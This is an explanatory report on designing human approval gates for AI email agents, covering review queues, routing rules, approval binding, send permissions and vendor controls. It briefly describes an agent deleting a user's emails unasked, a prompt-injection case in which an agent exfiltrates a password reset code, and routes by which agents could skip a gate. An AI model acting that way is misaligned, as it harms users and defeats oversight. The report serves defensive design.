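# Human approval gates in AI email workflows: review queues, routing and escalation

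## What an approval gate is and which failures it is meant to stop

An approval gate is a step that holds an AI-written email until a person accepts, edits or rejects it. Companies use these gates where a language model answers email in their name, for example in customer support. The person who decides is the reviewer, and the drafts waiting for a decision form the review queue.

Holding email for a second person's approval predates AI. Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, lets an administrator appoint a moderator for a mailing list or for messages that meet certain criteria. According to Microsoft's *Moderated recipients in Exchange Online*, the service stores the message in a special mailbox, and the moderator approves it, rejects it with an explanation, or ignores it until the request expires. The moderator of a staff mailing list reads an occasional announcement by a colleague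 who presumably knows the subject, whereas a reviewer of AI drafts may read hundreds of emails a day that are just as fluent when their facts are wrong.

Many of these programs are AI agents, in which a language model takes actions (sending mail, changing records) as well as producing text. According to the survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), approval at the moment of action is the only way of controlling an agent that pauses it and leaves the decision to a person. ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of Manus, another commercial agent, let the user allow or deny an action. LangChain, a software library for building agents, also lets the user edit it. Editing matters a good deal for email, because a reviewer who can only allow or deny must either send a good email with one wrong date or reject the whole email.

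### From arrival to delivery

In an invented example, a customer writes to a software company on a Tuesday. Her card shows two charges for March, and she wants one refunded. She also needs her account to work on Friday for a presentation.

Software classifies the message first. Sher explains in *Deploy Fin AI Agent over email* that Fin, Intercom's AI support agent, can label conversations by topic, sentiment, urgency or custom categories. A person can take over at this point. In Sher's example, a rule sends every message containing the word "billing" straight to the billing team, so there is no AI reply to review. Passing a message to someone with more authority, expertise or time is called escalation.

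If the message isn't routed to a person, the system first looks up facts. Fin draws on help articles, documents and past conversations, and can query outside systems through connectors. The model then writes a draft. The quality of the lookup limits every later step. If the payment system shows only one charge because the other has not cleared, the model will write a courteous, fluent draft telling the customer that she is mistaken.

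Automatic checks can follow. NiCE, which makes contact-centre software, compares the finished reply with the topics in the customer's email and flags any that the reply leaves out. A draft that dealt with the refund but left out Friday should trip that check. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, part of its guidance for agent builders, recommends filtering out policy violations automatically so that people spend their time on ambiguous cases.

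A routing rule then decides whether the draft goes out at once, waits for review, or goes to a particular person. Perera's *Human-in-the-Loop Agents* gives a small working example for AgentMail, a company that provides mailboxes for AI agents. The model returns a reply with four warning flags: a sensitive subject, a new recipient, an outside recipient, and a promise that the company could not take back. Twelve lines of ordinary code hold the draft if any flag is set or if the recipient is not on a list of known contacts. The model cannot release a held draft, but it can fail to raise a flag, and an unflagged draft to a known contact is sent without review.

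Our customer's refund would wait for the reviewer, who edits, approves or rejects the draft reply. When Perera tried the system on a refund request, the model produced a vague acknowledgement because it had neither the account data nor the authority to say more. Perera replaced the text with a decision and approved it. The software sends the message after approval, and a person then has at most a few seconds to intervene.

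Real systems leave steps out. A guide by Nylas, which sells email tools to developers, describes a workflow of fetching, classifying, drafting, queueing, reviewing and sending, with no lookup step. Intercom's *Resolve email tickets with Fin* advertises an agent that reads emails, then drafts and sends replies without human review, and hands over to a human only when it cannot resolve the matter.

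### Where the person stands

In the strictest arrangement, a person must approve every message. In Zendesk's support software, a tool called auto assist suggests replies, and the support worker must accept each one before it is sent. Assembled's *Agent Review for Email workflows* describes a setting in which the software prepares the reply and the changes to the customer's record, but waits for a person to confirm before sending the reply or making the changes.

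When only selected messages need approval, the rest go out unread. AWS proposes sorting an agent's actions by impact and reversibility. Some proceed alone, some proceed while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for consent. Email fits this scheme a little awkwardly because hardly any email can be reversed after it arrives. In practice, the sorting has to be based on impact or on a guess at how likely the draft is to be wrong.

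Delayed sending holds a message for a short time so that a person can cancel it. Gmail offers a window of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns staff and students that they have no other way to recall a message. If nobody reviews the message during the window, it goes out, whereas an approval gate would hold it until someone approved it.

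A company can also check a sample of messages after sending. This cannot stop the sampled emails, and Perera makes the same point about reading logs. The simplest suggestion in AgentMail's *How do I build a human-in-the-loop workflow?*, copying a manager on every email the agent sends, has the same limit, because the customer may read the message before the manager does. Sampling is still worth doing because it shows what the routing rule has let through, which helps the company correct the rule. Engineers often call a person whose consent the system awaits "in the loop", and a person who watches and may step in "on the loop".

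### Assistants and agents with permission to send

Zendesk's auto assist helps a support worker, who sends the reply under their own name. Fin is allowed to send replies itself, and they go out from the company's domain without anyone approving them.

In general-purpose products, a setting now determines whether the assistant asks for approval before sending an email. Anthropic lets its assistant Claude send, reply to and forward Gmail messages. Outside Auto mode, Claude asks for approval each time by default, and the owners of Team and Enterprise plans decide whether members can skip this step. 9to5Google reported the change in August 2026 and pointed out that a reply could now be sent "sight-unseen". TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes ChatGPT showing the reviewer the exact message and waiting for a click on "Allow". OpenAI also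 offers tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, so work can begin when nobody is at the screen.

A draft folder can look like an approval gate without being one. AgentMail points out that an agent can skip the review if its own credentials allow it to send, whatever the workflow diagram shows. Whether a gate exists therefore depends on the agent's permissions, which the reviewer usually can't see from the queue.

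### Nine failures

A gate has to deal with rather different kinds of trouble, some of which the gate itself creates.

1. Wrong content: the email states something false. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, list invented facts among the common problems of AI-written replies to patients.
2. Missing content: the email leaves out something the recipient needs. Sher notes that Fin generally does not read forwarded text, so a customer who forwards an invoice with "please see below" may get an answer that ignores the invoice.
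3. Wrong recipient or attachment. Fin replies to everyone on a thread unless an administrator changes the default. In TechRadar's test ChatGPT delivered the email but could not attach the file.
4. Unauthorised promise: the email commits the company to a refund, a fee waiver or a contract term that nobody with authority has agreed to.
5. Missed urgency: the system treats a pressing message as routine, or as nothing. The Nylas guide sorts mail into urgent, routine and spam, and drafts replies only to urgent and routine mail. A complaint that the model takes for spam never produces a draft.
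6. Late or lost reply. Approval requests in Exchange Online expire after two days, but the clean-up runs only every seven, so a message that the moderator ignores can hang for up to nine days before the sender hears anything.
7. Double sending. Mail systems sometimes announce the same incoming message twice, and a program that crashes halfway may repeat its work on restarting. Nylas warns of both.
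8. A draft manipulated by incoming mail. Prompt injection is text in an incoming message or file that an AI model treats as instructions. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that is looking for a restaurant, comes across a malicious comment, and follows its order to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and pass it to a hostile website.
9. A message that never met the gate. In Exchange Online the moderator's own messages skip approval. If someone writes to twelve recipients and only one of them is a moderated group, the other eleven get their copies immediately.

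A person reading a draft can in principle spot wrong content, missing content, a wrong recipient or attachment, and an unauthorised promise, but some of these take much more work to find than others. Anyone who knows the refund policy can recognise an improper refund from the draft alone. A reviewer must check the payment record to find a wrong amount, and read the customer's email alongside the reply to find an omission. A manipulated draft may look ordinary. Careful reading doesn't prevent duplicate emails, messages that bypass the gate, or complaints that never lead to a draft, and it makes late replies more likely.

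Reviewers also miss errors that are in plain view. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently, and a queue of fluent, mostly correct emails seems likely to encourage it.

### A mailbox with 1,000 drafts a day

Suppose a support mailbox produces 1,000 AI drafts in an eight-hour day and 50 of them are faulty, meaning they would cause harm or need correction if sent unchanged. Both figures are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, because no measured rate applies to support mail in general. Hu and colleagues cite a study of 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of the AI drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death, and another in which urologists found only 47% of AI replies acceptable. Those studies used older models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and measured different things.

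The assumed mailbox produces 125 drafts an hour, or one every 29 seconds. Nineteen drafts in twenty are fine, so a reviewer who approves everything without reading will be right 95% of the time. A useful measure is therefore the catch rate, the share of faulty drafts reaching reviewers that they correct or reject. If reviewers saw all 1,000 drafts and had a catch rate of 80%, they would stop 40 of the 50 faulty drafts and let 10 through. Those 10 are residual faults, meaning faulty emails that the company still sends after routing and review. Late replies, duplicates and bypasses are additional failures, because they can happen even when the draft is good.

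Even a 30-second cancellation window would be demanding here, because one person watching it would have about one message on the screen at any moment, all day, with 30 seconds to decide on each. The mailbox also falls far short of Nylas's standard for sending without a reviewer, which is at least 14 days of drafting without sending, with no drafts that would have been wrong to send.

### What the evidence consists of

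Product documentation usually comes from the software's seller and describes how a gate behaves when it works. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* lists catching errors that AI might miss as one reason for human review, but gives no figure for how often this happens. Calculations estimate queues and the faults left after review from assumed error rates and reading speeds. Experiments can measure the catch rate because the experimenter plants the faults. For example, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 approval decisions on four versions of an approval screen. Deployed systems show what people do in ordinary work, without planted faults. Incident reports cover only failures that came to light, so they are a poor guide to how often failures happen. Rules and enforcement records show what authorities require of a review and what they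 have penalised.

The best measurements from daily work come from hospitals. Patients in the United States write to their doctors through portals attached to the electronic health record, and several hospital systems now show the clinician an AI draft next to the patient's message. Hu and colleagues found 23 studies of such drafting. Seven took place in live record systems, and all seven were pilots that used Epic's software with OpenAI's GPT-4. The clinician chooses between "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply", and researchers can count those choices, compare the draft with the final text and time the work. The basic task is the same as in reviewing support mail, where someone reads an incoming message and a machine's proposed answer and decides what to send.

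Patient portals differ considerably from support inboxes, though. A portal message is tied to a known patient's account, and the reply stays in the same closed system, while a support address takes mail from anyone, including people trying to manipulate the model. Portals can also have a wrong-recipient problem, since a parent may be writing through a teenager's account. Hu and colleagues report two cases in which a draft disclosed confidential information unprompted in such an exchange. Clinicians are trained in the subject of the message and could write the answer themselves, which may not be true of a support worker handling a billing dispute. The AI in these pilots could not send messages, so the pilots provide no evidence about routing rules that let some drafts go out unread.

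On average, clinicians also used no more than 20% of the drafts. A clinician who starts with a blank reply may have found an error in the draft, disliked its tone, or never read it, so the share of drafts left unused is not a catch rate.

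## How email approval gates are built

The software stores a refund reply awaiting review as a database record with a status. The gate's guarantees depend on which programs are allowed to change that status and what they check first. Makers' documentation is fair evidence of how this works, but published code is better because a reader can trace what would happen after a crash or a second click on "approve". Neither source shows how carefully people review the emails.

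### The states of a draft

For the customer with two charges for March, the model writes a reply and the software saves it as *created*. Because the draft includes a refund, the routing rule marks it *held*. When a reviewer opens it, the status becomes *claimed*, which keeps colleagues from working on the same reply. The reviewer corrects the amount (*edited*) and clicks approve (*approved*). A separate program then passes the email to the mail server and marks it *sent*. A draft becomes *rejected* if the reviewer refuses it, or *expired* if nobody decides before a deadline.

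| Change of status | What the software must check |
|---|---|
| Created to held | The routing rule has tested the final text and the real recipients |
| Held to claimed | Nobody else has claimed the draft, and this reviewer may see it |
| Claimed to edited | The person editing holds the claim; the edit becomes a new version and cancels any earlier approval |
| Claimed or edited to approved | This reviewer may approve this kind of email; the approved version is the one on the screen; the deadline has not passed |
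| Approved to sent | The content still matches the approval; every recipient may still receive it; no reply to the same email has already gone out |
| Claimed or edited to rejected | The reviewer holds the claim; no program can send the draft afterwards |
| Held or claimed to expired | The deadline has passed without a decision; sending now needs a new approval |

Products often use fewer states. Perera's demonstration agent has three (pending, approved and rejected), and an edited reply stays pending until someone approves it. The reviewer's commands work only on pending entries, so nobody can approve a reply that a colleague has rejected. Perera included a reject command because reviewers would otherwise have to send a bad reply or leave it in the queue.

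Approval and sending can be hours apart. Lightfield's *How For review works* describes the review queue in a customer-records product that also sends timed series of messages. An ordinary automated email goes out when a reviewer approves it. If the email belongs to a timed series, approval only records the decision, and the email leaves later, in the series' sending window. In a system like this, anything that can edit the draft during the wait could change the email after approval, so the software has to check it again just before sending.

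An approval gate can easily test the wrong recipient. Perera's policy code checks whether the address in the model's proposal is on the list of known contacts, but the sending code ignores that address and replies to whoever sent the incoming email. If a stranger writes in and the model fills in a known customer's address, the check passes and the stranger gets the reply. The model is instructed to raise a flag when the two addresses differ, but a hostile email may stop it from doing so. The mail service would still block the reply if the stranger weren't on its own list of permitted recipients.

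### Who holds the right to send

The simplest gate is a sentence in the model's instructions telling it to ask before sending. But the model reads that sentence alongside incoming emails, so an attacker could write an email that overrides it. Models also disregard instructions when nobody is attacking them. For example, an agent called OpenClaw deleted a Meta researcher's emails, as Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* mentions. A developer who rewrites the instructions for another reason may also delete the sentence by accident. Perera puts the review rules in application code so that changing the prompt can't remove them.

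A safer design prevents the agent from sending email. A program identifies itself to a mail service with a secret string called an API key, and each key can have different permissions. AgentMail recommends giving the agent a key that can create drafts, and can read and update them if the agent revises its work, but cannot send, reply or release a draft. The approval tool has a separate key that can release drafts. If the agent tries to send anyway, the mail service rejects the request, however the model interprets its instructions. Scheduling a draft for later delivery also requires permission to release it, so the agent can't use scheduling to get around the restriction.

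A list of permitted recipients adds a barrier that doesn't depend on the routing rule. AgentMail rejects any message to an address or domain not on the list, provided the agent's key can't edit the list. In Perera's test, the policy code allowed a routine reply, but the mail service rejected it because the customer was on the program's contact list and not on the service's list. Blocking this harmless email was a nuisance, but the same check would have stopped a harmful one.

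The list of allowed recipients also applies to approved drafts, so the service would reject a support team's reply to a new customer who isn't on it, even if a reviewer had approved the reply. AgentMail suggests using two inboxes with separate keys. One sends automatically to listed recipients, and the other holds drafts for everyone else.

In Perera's demonstration, one program uses one key to read the mail and to send both routine replies and approved drafts. The model cannot call the mail service, but a bug in the program could still send an email by mistake. Perera therefore lists separate keys among the changes to make before real use.

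Gmail takes a different approach. Google's *configure mcp server* guide explains how to connect agents to Gmail through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside tools. An agent connected this way inherits the user's permissions, including permission to send email, so Google's server has to stop each attempt to send and ask the user. This can work just as well, as long as the agent has no other way into the mailbox.

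### Approval binding

Approval binding guarantees that the message sent is exactly the message approved. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from data. Changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. The software calculates a hash of the recipients, subject, body and attachments when the reviewer approves, and again just before sending. If the two hashes differ, the software returns the draft to the queue.

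```
approve(draft_id, reviewer, screen_hash):
    in one database transaction:
        d = load(draft_id)
        require d.status is CLAIMED or EDITED
        require d.claimed_by == reviewer
        require may_approve(reviewer, d) and now < d.deadline
        require hash(content(d)) == screen_hash
        d.approved_hash = screen_hash
        d.status = APPROVED
        log(draft_id, reviewer, "approved", screen_hash)

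send_approved(draft_id):            # only this service can send
    copy = load(draft_id)
    require copy.status is APPROVED
    require hash(content(copy)) == copy.approved_hash
    require every recipient of copy is permitted
    mail.send(content(copy), key = copy.incoming_email_id)
    mark draft_id as SENT and log the result
```

The `screen_hash` value comes from the page the reviewer was viewing. If the draft changed after the page loaded, the approval fails and the reviewer has to look again. The sending service loads the draft once, then checks and sends that copy, because the draft could change between two loads. The agent must have no write access to `approved_hash`, or it could replace both the text and the hash.

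Perera's code has no such check. On approval, it tells the mail service to send the stored draft with a given ID, whatever that draft now contains. The queue command prints text from a separate local file and cuts it off after 160 characters. This does little harm in the demonstration, because the model can't reach the stored draft. It would matter more for an agent with the permissions that AgentMail suggests for revising drafts. That agent can't send anything, but it could rewrite a draft while the reviewer is reading the old version, and the reviewer's approval would then send the new one. A developer could prevent this by removing the agent's permission to update a draft once it is held, or by sending the approved copy instead of the stored draft.

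Cloudflare's approval system is for agents that act by writing and running small programs. When a program reaches an action that needs approval, the system records the action and its arguments (for an email, these would be the recipients and text) and stops before carrying it out. After approval, it runs the same program again, takes the results of the earlier steps from a stored log, and performs the approved action. The model can't write a new program in the meantime. Cloudflare's worked example adds an entry to a software project's issue list, so the application to email here is an inference.

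Developers also have to decide what the hash covers. For attachments, it should cover the file's contents, since someone can replace a file and keep its name. The system should expand "Reply all" into the actual addresses before the reviewer sees the email. Links to shared documents are harder to handle because the hash covers only the link, and anyone with edit access can still change the document.

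The conversation can also change while a draft is waiting. Suppose our customer writes again to say that the second charge has disappeared from her statement. The refund would still match what was approved, but it would no longer be appropriate. Including the latest message's ID in the hash would force a new decision whenever the customer writes again. Lightfield has a narrower safeguard. When a later run proposes the same change, the new draft replaces the pending one, so the reviewer doesn't find both.

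### Sending once

If the connection drops after the sending program submits the refund reply to the mail service but before it receives a response, the program can't determine whether the email was sent. The customer may get two replies if the program tries again, or none if it doesn't.

An idempotency key prevents duplicate sends if the mail service supports one. The key is a label that the program attaches to a send request. If a later request has the same key, the service returns the original result without sending the email again. Perera makes the key for an automatic reply from the incoming email's ID, and the key for an approved draft from the draft's ID.

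Perera concludes that a run that crashes and restarts cannot send twice, which seems slightly too strong. The program saves its list of handled emails only after sending a reply, so if it crashes between the two steps, it treats the email as new on restarting and asks the model for another reply. This time the model may raise a flag it didn't raise before. The second reply then goes to the review queue, and if a reviewer approves it, it is sent under a different label and the customer gets two answers. A dropped connection can have the same result, because the code returns any failed email to the start of the process. The program could avoid this by saving the decision and the text before it contacts the mail service, so that after a crash it would repeat the same request with the same label.

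If a mail service does not offer such labels, the program can search the sent folder before retrying, or leave uncertain cases to a person. A company that retries automatically without either precaution accepts some duplicates in exchange for fewer lost replies.

### Restarts, claims and records

A draft may wait overnight or over a weekend for approval. If the queue exists only in a running program's memory, a restart empties it and the customer gets no reply. Cloudflare stores the waiting task on disk, so an approval can take months without keeping an agent running. Developers can also set a timeout after which the software escalates or rejects the request.

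Shared queues also need to prevent two reviewers from taking the same draft at once. The standard method is a conditional update, in which the database changes a draft's status to "claimed by Ana" only if it is still "held". If Ben tries to claim the draft a moment later, his update changes nothing, and his screen can show that Ana has it. Claims should expire after a while so that a reviewer who steps away with a draft open doesn't block it.

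Perera's single-file queue can lose the record of an approval because each command reads the whole file when it starts and later writes the whole file back. If a reviewer approves a draft while the program is still processing new mail, the program overwrites the file with its older copy. The draft reappears as pending and the approval disappears from the log. Approving it again does no harm, since the mail service recognises the label, but a company that relies on the log would have no record of the first decision. Perera advises moving to a database as soon as more than one process or reviewer uses the queue.

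An email system can let someone see a draft without letting them send it. In Lightfield, only a reviewer whose connected account matches the draft's "from" address can send an automated email. An administrator can view the draft but can't send it in a colleague's name. Every draft must also have at least one reviewer, and if the software finds no suitable person, it doesn't create the draft. The incoming email may then go unanswered unless something else draws attention to it.

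A company may want two approvals for sensitive actions. Cloudflare's sample code rejects a second approval from the same user, but it takes the user's name from the page that sends the request. The sample page for single approvals always sends the name "admin", so a developer who copied it unchanged would have a log in which "admin" approved everything. The code is a teaching example, and a real system would take the name from the reviewer's login.

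Sample logs have other gaps. Cloudflare's audit table stores the decision, the reviewer, the time and a reason, but not the content that the reviewer approved. Its documentation calls the table immutable, but the code creates an ordinary database table, which any program with write access to the database could alter. Perera's log records that an edit took place but neither version of the text, and the queue entry keeps only the new one. The company therefore can't compare what the model wrote with what the customer received, which is the obvious first step in estimating how many faulty drafts its reviewers catch. A better log would store both texts, the reason for the hold, the approved hash and the mail service's ID for the sent message, and the agent wouldn't have write access to it.

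### Controls from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google made its MCP servers for Gmail and other Workspace products generally available on 24 November 2026, with built-in user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls (*Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control*, 2026). According to Mynavi News, a Japanese news site, an outside agent can write drafts without confirmation, but the user must confirm before it sends email outside the organisation, changes who can see a Drive file, or edits data in bulk. The site also reports that administrators set the policy and that Google applies the organisation's existing data-loss rules, which restrict the movement of sensitive information. Google records the agents' actions and the users' approvals.

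It isn't entirely clear what happens by default if an organisation's administrator does nothing. Mynavi News says confirmation follows the administrator's policy, whereas Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) reports that Google's servers enforce confirmation for sensitive operations such as sending email. Google plans to add approvals that expire after a set time.

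Google puts confirmation in the server because an AI agent can hold a valid access token, the digital pass that lets a program act for a user, and still do something the user never intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*, Google argues that its older interfaces suited programs working at human speed, where a valid token implied that the user wanted the action. Help Net Security quotes two Google executives who conclude that human confirmation has to "live in the request path", the route that every request takes to reach the data.

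From 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require agents to use its Workspace MCP servers. Agents that call the older interfaces directly will face low usage limits and breach the terms, but their calls will still work (Smith, 2026, *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*). Those calls presumably bypass the new server's confirmation step. Identification also starts with the developer, who ticks a box to declare that a program is an agent. The terms forbid disguising an agent, and Google can cut off or suspend those who do. This should be enough to make most commercial developers comply. Withholding a permission from the agent gives stronger protection because it also works against developers who ignore the terms.

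Smith found that, at launch, only Google's partners could use the Gmail server's tools for sending, replying and changing an existing draft. Without partner access, an agent revising a reply after feedback had to create a second draft and leave the first in the folder, so a hurried person could send the wrong one.

Google has separate controls for Workspace Studio, its tool for building automated workflows without writing code. At first, Studio could draft emails but not send them. On 17 August, Google added sending, along with a setting that lets administrators require users to confirm before a workflow shares data externally (*New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases*, 2026). Administrators can also disable specific types of step. On some editions, data-loss rules can block a workflow or require a review, depending on the data involved.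 New workflows run with only the permissions they need, but at launch this limit did not apply to existing ones.

IT之家's *微软给 Copilot AI 智能体加“刹车”* (2026), a Chinese report relaying an article by Neowin, describes an approval control for Microsoft's Copilot Studio, where companies build agents and connect them to email, ticketing and payment systems. The control applies to each tool separately. Once someone configures approval for an action such as sending email, the agent can't carry it out alone. A company that never configures approval seems to get no protection from the feature. Microsoft planned to begin the rollout in September 2026.

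By default, Anthropic's Claude needs the user's approval before it sends email from Gmail. According to Engadget, Claude shows a warning about prompt injection when a user first lets it send email. Claude can move messages to the trash but can't delete them permanently, so wrongly trashing an email is easier to undo than wrongly sending one.

| Control | What needs consent | Default | Who can change it | Status |
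|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace, outside agents | Sending email externally, changing Drive sharing, bulk edits | Reports differ on whether it applies without a policy | Administrators | Two-week rollout from 24 November 2026 |
| Google Workspace Studio | Workflow steps that share data externally | Applies where administrators enforce it | Administrators | Administrator settings from 17 August 2026; user features from 20 August |
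| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Chosen actions, such as sending email | Applies once configured | Unclear from the report | Rollout planned from September 2026 |
| Claude for Gmail | Sending, replying, forwarding | On, outside Auto mode | Users; on Team and Enterprise plans, owners decide whether members may | Available since August 2026 |

Google's and Anthropic's confirmation requests go to the user whose agent is acting. This suits an employee with a personal AI assistant, but a support team with a shared mailbox also needs a queue, a way for reviewers to claim messages, and rules about who may approve what. The team would have to build or buy these separately.

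A buyer can test approval binding in any of these products without seeing the code. The buyer opens the confirmation, changes the draft in another window if the product allows it, approves, and checks what arrives.

### Which of the nine failures software can close

Software can almost completely prevent two of the nine failures. Messages aren't sent twice if the program saves its decision before acting and the mail service ignores repeat requests with the same label. Messages don't bypass the gate if the agent has no permission to send and a separate service releases only those that the routing rule or a reviewer has approved.

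The second guarantee covers only the routes someone has thought of. Smith's inventory of Google's servers lists one that can send chat messages and another that can create calendar events, and a calendar invitation can carry text to an outsider's inbox. An agent that controls a browser logged in to webmail can also press Send. The guarantee doesn't mean a person has read every email either, since the routing rule may let routine replies go out without review.

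Four other failures become less likely or less damaging. Durable storage prevents a restart from losing a reply, though it doesn't make reviewers answer sooner. A list of allowed recipients blocks email to strangers but not to the wrong customer on the list, and approval binding prevents anyone from changing the recipient or attachment after approval. Prompt injection can still shape a draft, but an agent without permission to send can't send it by itself. For unauthorised promises, Perera suggests a fuller policy could check transaction amounts and account status. Such a rule can hold an email offering a $900 refund, but it will probably miss a vague promise such as "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket".

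None of the mechanisms in this section checks what an email means, so they don't detect wrong content, missing content or missed urgency. A draft that wrongly tells our customer there was only one charge can pass every check on recipients, versions, claims and permissions. If a reviewer approves it, approval binding ensures that the customer receives exactly that text, including the error.

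## Deciding which drafts need a person

### The review threshold

Reading a draft costs money whether or not it contains a mistake, so a company needs some rule for when reading is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that a draft is faulty, L the loss if a faulty email reaches the customer, c the cost of one review, and d the catch rate. Sending the draft unread costs p × L on average. Reviewing it costs c, and the reviewer still misses a share 1 − d of the faults, which makes c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is cheaper when

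p × d × L > c

and the threshold is therefore p = c/(dL).

Suppose a review costs $1, which is two minutes of someone paid $30 an hour, and a faulty email costs $100. If reviewers catch 60% of faults, review is worth the cost for any draft with more than a 1.7% chance of being faulty. If they catch only a third, the threshold rises to 3%. Worse reviewing therefore justifies reviewing fewer drafts, because each dollar spent prevents less harm. The average draft in the invented mailbox has a 5% chance of being faulty, so a company that knew nothing else about its drafts should have someone read all 1,000.

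The review cost is fairly easy to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, multiplies review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. The loss is harder to estimate and varies widely between emails. If a wrong status update costs $5 in apologies, the threshold for status updates is 33%. If a mistaken promise costs $900, the threshold is about 0.2%, and hardly any draft with such a promise should go out unread. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives nearly the same rule for software that reads financial documents, and concludes that no single confidence cut-off suits fields with different stakes.

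That paper also lists complications that the simple rule leaves out, among them delay and errors that reviewers introduce. Let w be the cost of making the customer wait, and h the chance that a reviewer turns a good draft into a faulty one. The threshold becomes

p = (c + w + hL) / ((d + h)L)

Setting w to 50 cents and h to half a percent (both invented figures) roughly doubles the threshold, from 1.7% to 3.3%. For an urgent message w is larger, which is a reason to put the draft at the front of the queue.

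Delay also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a threshold of the same form as c/(dL), but gives each minute of a reviewer's time more weight as the queue grows. In one worked example, risky drafts became more common, checking them lengthened the queue, and the threshold rose from 10.6% to 32.9%. This is a calculation with chosen parameters, so it shows how a cost-minimising team would behave, not what real teams do. The result is still a little alarming, because the rule lets more doubtful drafts through just when they are more common.

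### Chow's rule and learning to defer

The threshold comes from the reject option, which lets a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) decline to answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces it to work by Chow and Hellman in 1970. Under Chow's rule, if the penalty is 1 for an error and c for declining, a program should answer only when its confidence exceeds 1 − c. If the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the program needs to be more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter once it is above the threshold, because 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. An email router likewise only has to judge correctly whether each draft is above or below the threshold.

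*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes how Chow's rule can also handle a penalty for declining that varies from case to case. This suits email, where checking an amount against a payment record takes longer than checking the tone.

Chow's rule doesn't account for how well the person does after the program declines. If reviewers caught everything, d would be 1 and the email rule would give Chow's threshold of c/L, or 1% in the example. Learning to defer drops that assumption. In Mozannar and Sontag (2020), *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the best policy hands a case over only when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. They note that the expert may have information the model lacks.

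For the customer with two charges for March, a reviewer will find the second charge if they can look at the card processor's pending transactions. If they see only the record that misled the model, they will probably approve the same mistake. The catch rate for that draft is then close to zero, and holding it only makes the customer wait longer.

In Mozannar and Sontag's setup, the expert decides without relying on the model's answer, whereas a reviewer at an approval gate starts from the draft. Because of automation bias, testing how well support staff answer billing questions from scratch may overstate how many wrong answers they would catch in drafts.

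A company with several reviewers must also decide who gets which draft. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) argues that ordinary learning to defer would give every case to the best analyst, who ought to be working on the hardest ones. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), Alves, Leitão and colleagues estimate each analyst's chance of error and assign all the cases together, within each person's workload limit. They tested this on fraud detection with teams of nine simulated analysts, but real reviewers may make more mistakes as their workload approaches the limit.

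### What a routing rule can look at

Most email products use rules of thumb as proxies for p or L instead of calculating a threshold. Zoho's *Designing human approval loops for AI email agents* (2026) lists four considerations: whether the action is reversible, who receives the email, what the content commits the company to, and how confident and experienced the agent is. Low-risk mail goes out without review, medium-risk mail waits for approval, and high-risk mail goes to a person who may take over entirely.

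The double-charge example shows how much such rules differ. One possible draft offers the customer a refund, and another wrongly tells her she was charged only once.

| The rule holds a draft if | Refund offer | "There was only one charge" |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is billing | Held | Held |
| The recipient is new | Sent, since she is a known customer | Sent |
| It mentions a payment or makes a promise | Held | Held if the rule looks for any mention of money; sent if it looks for promises |
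| The request is unlike past mail | Sent, since double charges are common | Sent |
| The model is unsure | Depends on the model | Probably sent, since the payment record supports it |

The topic rule does best here because it holds every billing reply, but this means reviewers also have to read all the correct ones. A rule that holds mail to outsiders works well for an employee's personal assistant, which rarely writes to them, but it would hold nearly everything a support mailbox sends. Rules about promises mainly catch drafts with a large L and miss ordinary false statements.

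Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish between two reasons a model can fail. The case may be unlike its training examples, or it may be a familiar kind of case for which the model cannot work out the right answer. A filter that only compares incoming mail with past mail can detect unfamiliar messages, but it generally misses the second kind of failure because it doesn't check the model's answer. If the company changes its refund policy, for example, customers will keep asking the same questions, so the filter won't flag them even though the old answers are now wrong.

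It helps to combine a confidence score with a risk rule. Muhammad's *Human-in-the-Loop Design for Email Agents* describes a support agent that scores how well a help article matches the customer's question. At 0.85 or above, the agent drafts a reply from the article. Between 0.60 and 0.85, it drafts a reply and cites the article for the reviewer. Below 0.60, it leaves the reply to a person. A separate risk rule overrides the score. In one example, a refund request matches the refund article at 0.91 but still needs approval, because a mistaken refund can be costly even when the match is good.

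The arithmetic supports him, because even if 0.91 meant a 91% chance that the reply was right, the remaining 9% would be more than five times the 1.7% threshold. The score actually measures how well the question matches the article, which is weak evidence of whether the reply applies the article correctly. Muhammad's agent never sends without approval, so his tiers only determine how closely a person should check each draft. His description of the policy has the agent draft refund replies for approval, but his sample configuration file forbids drafting them.

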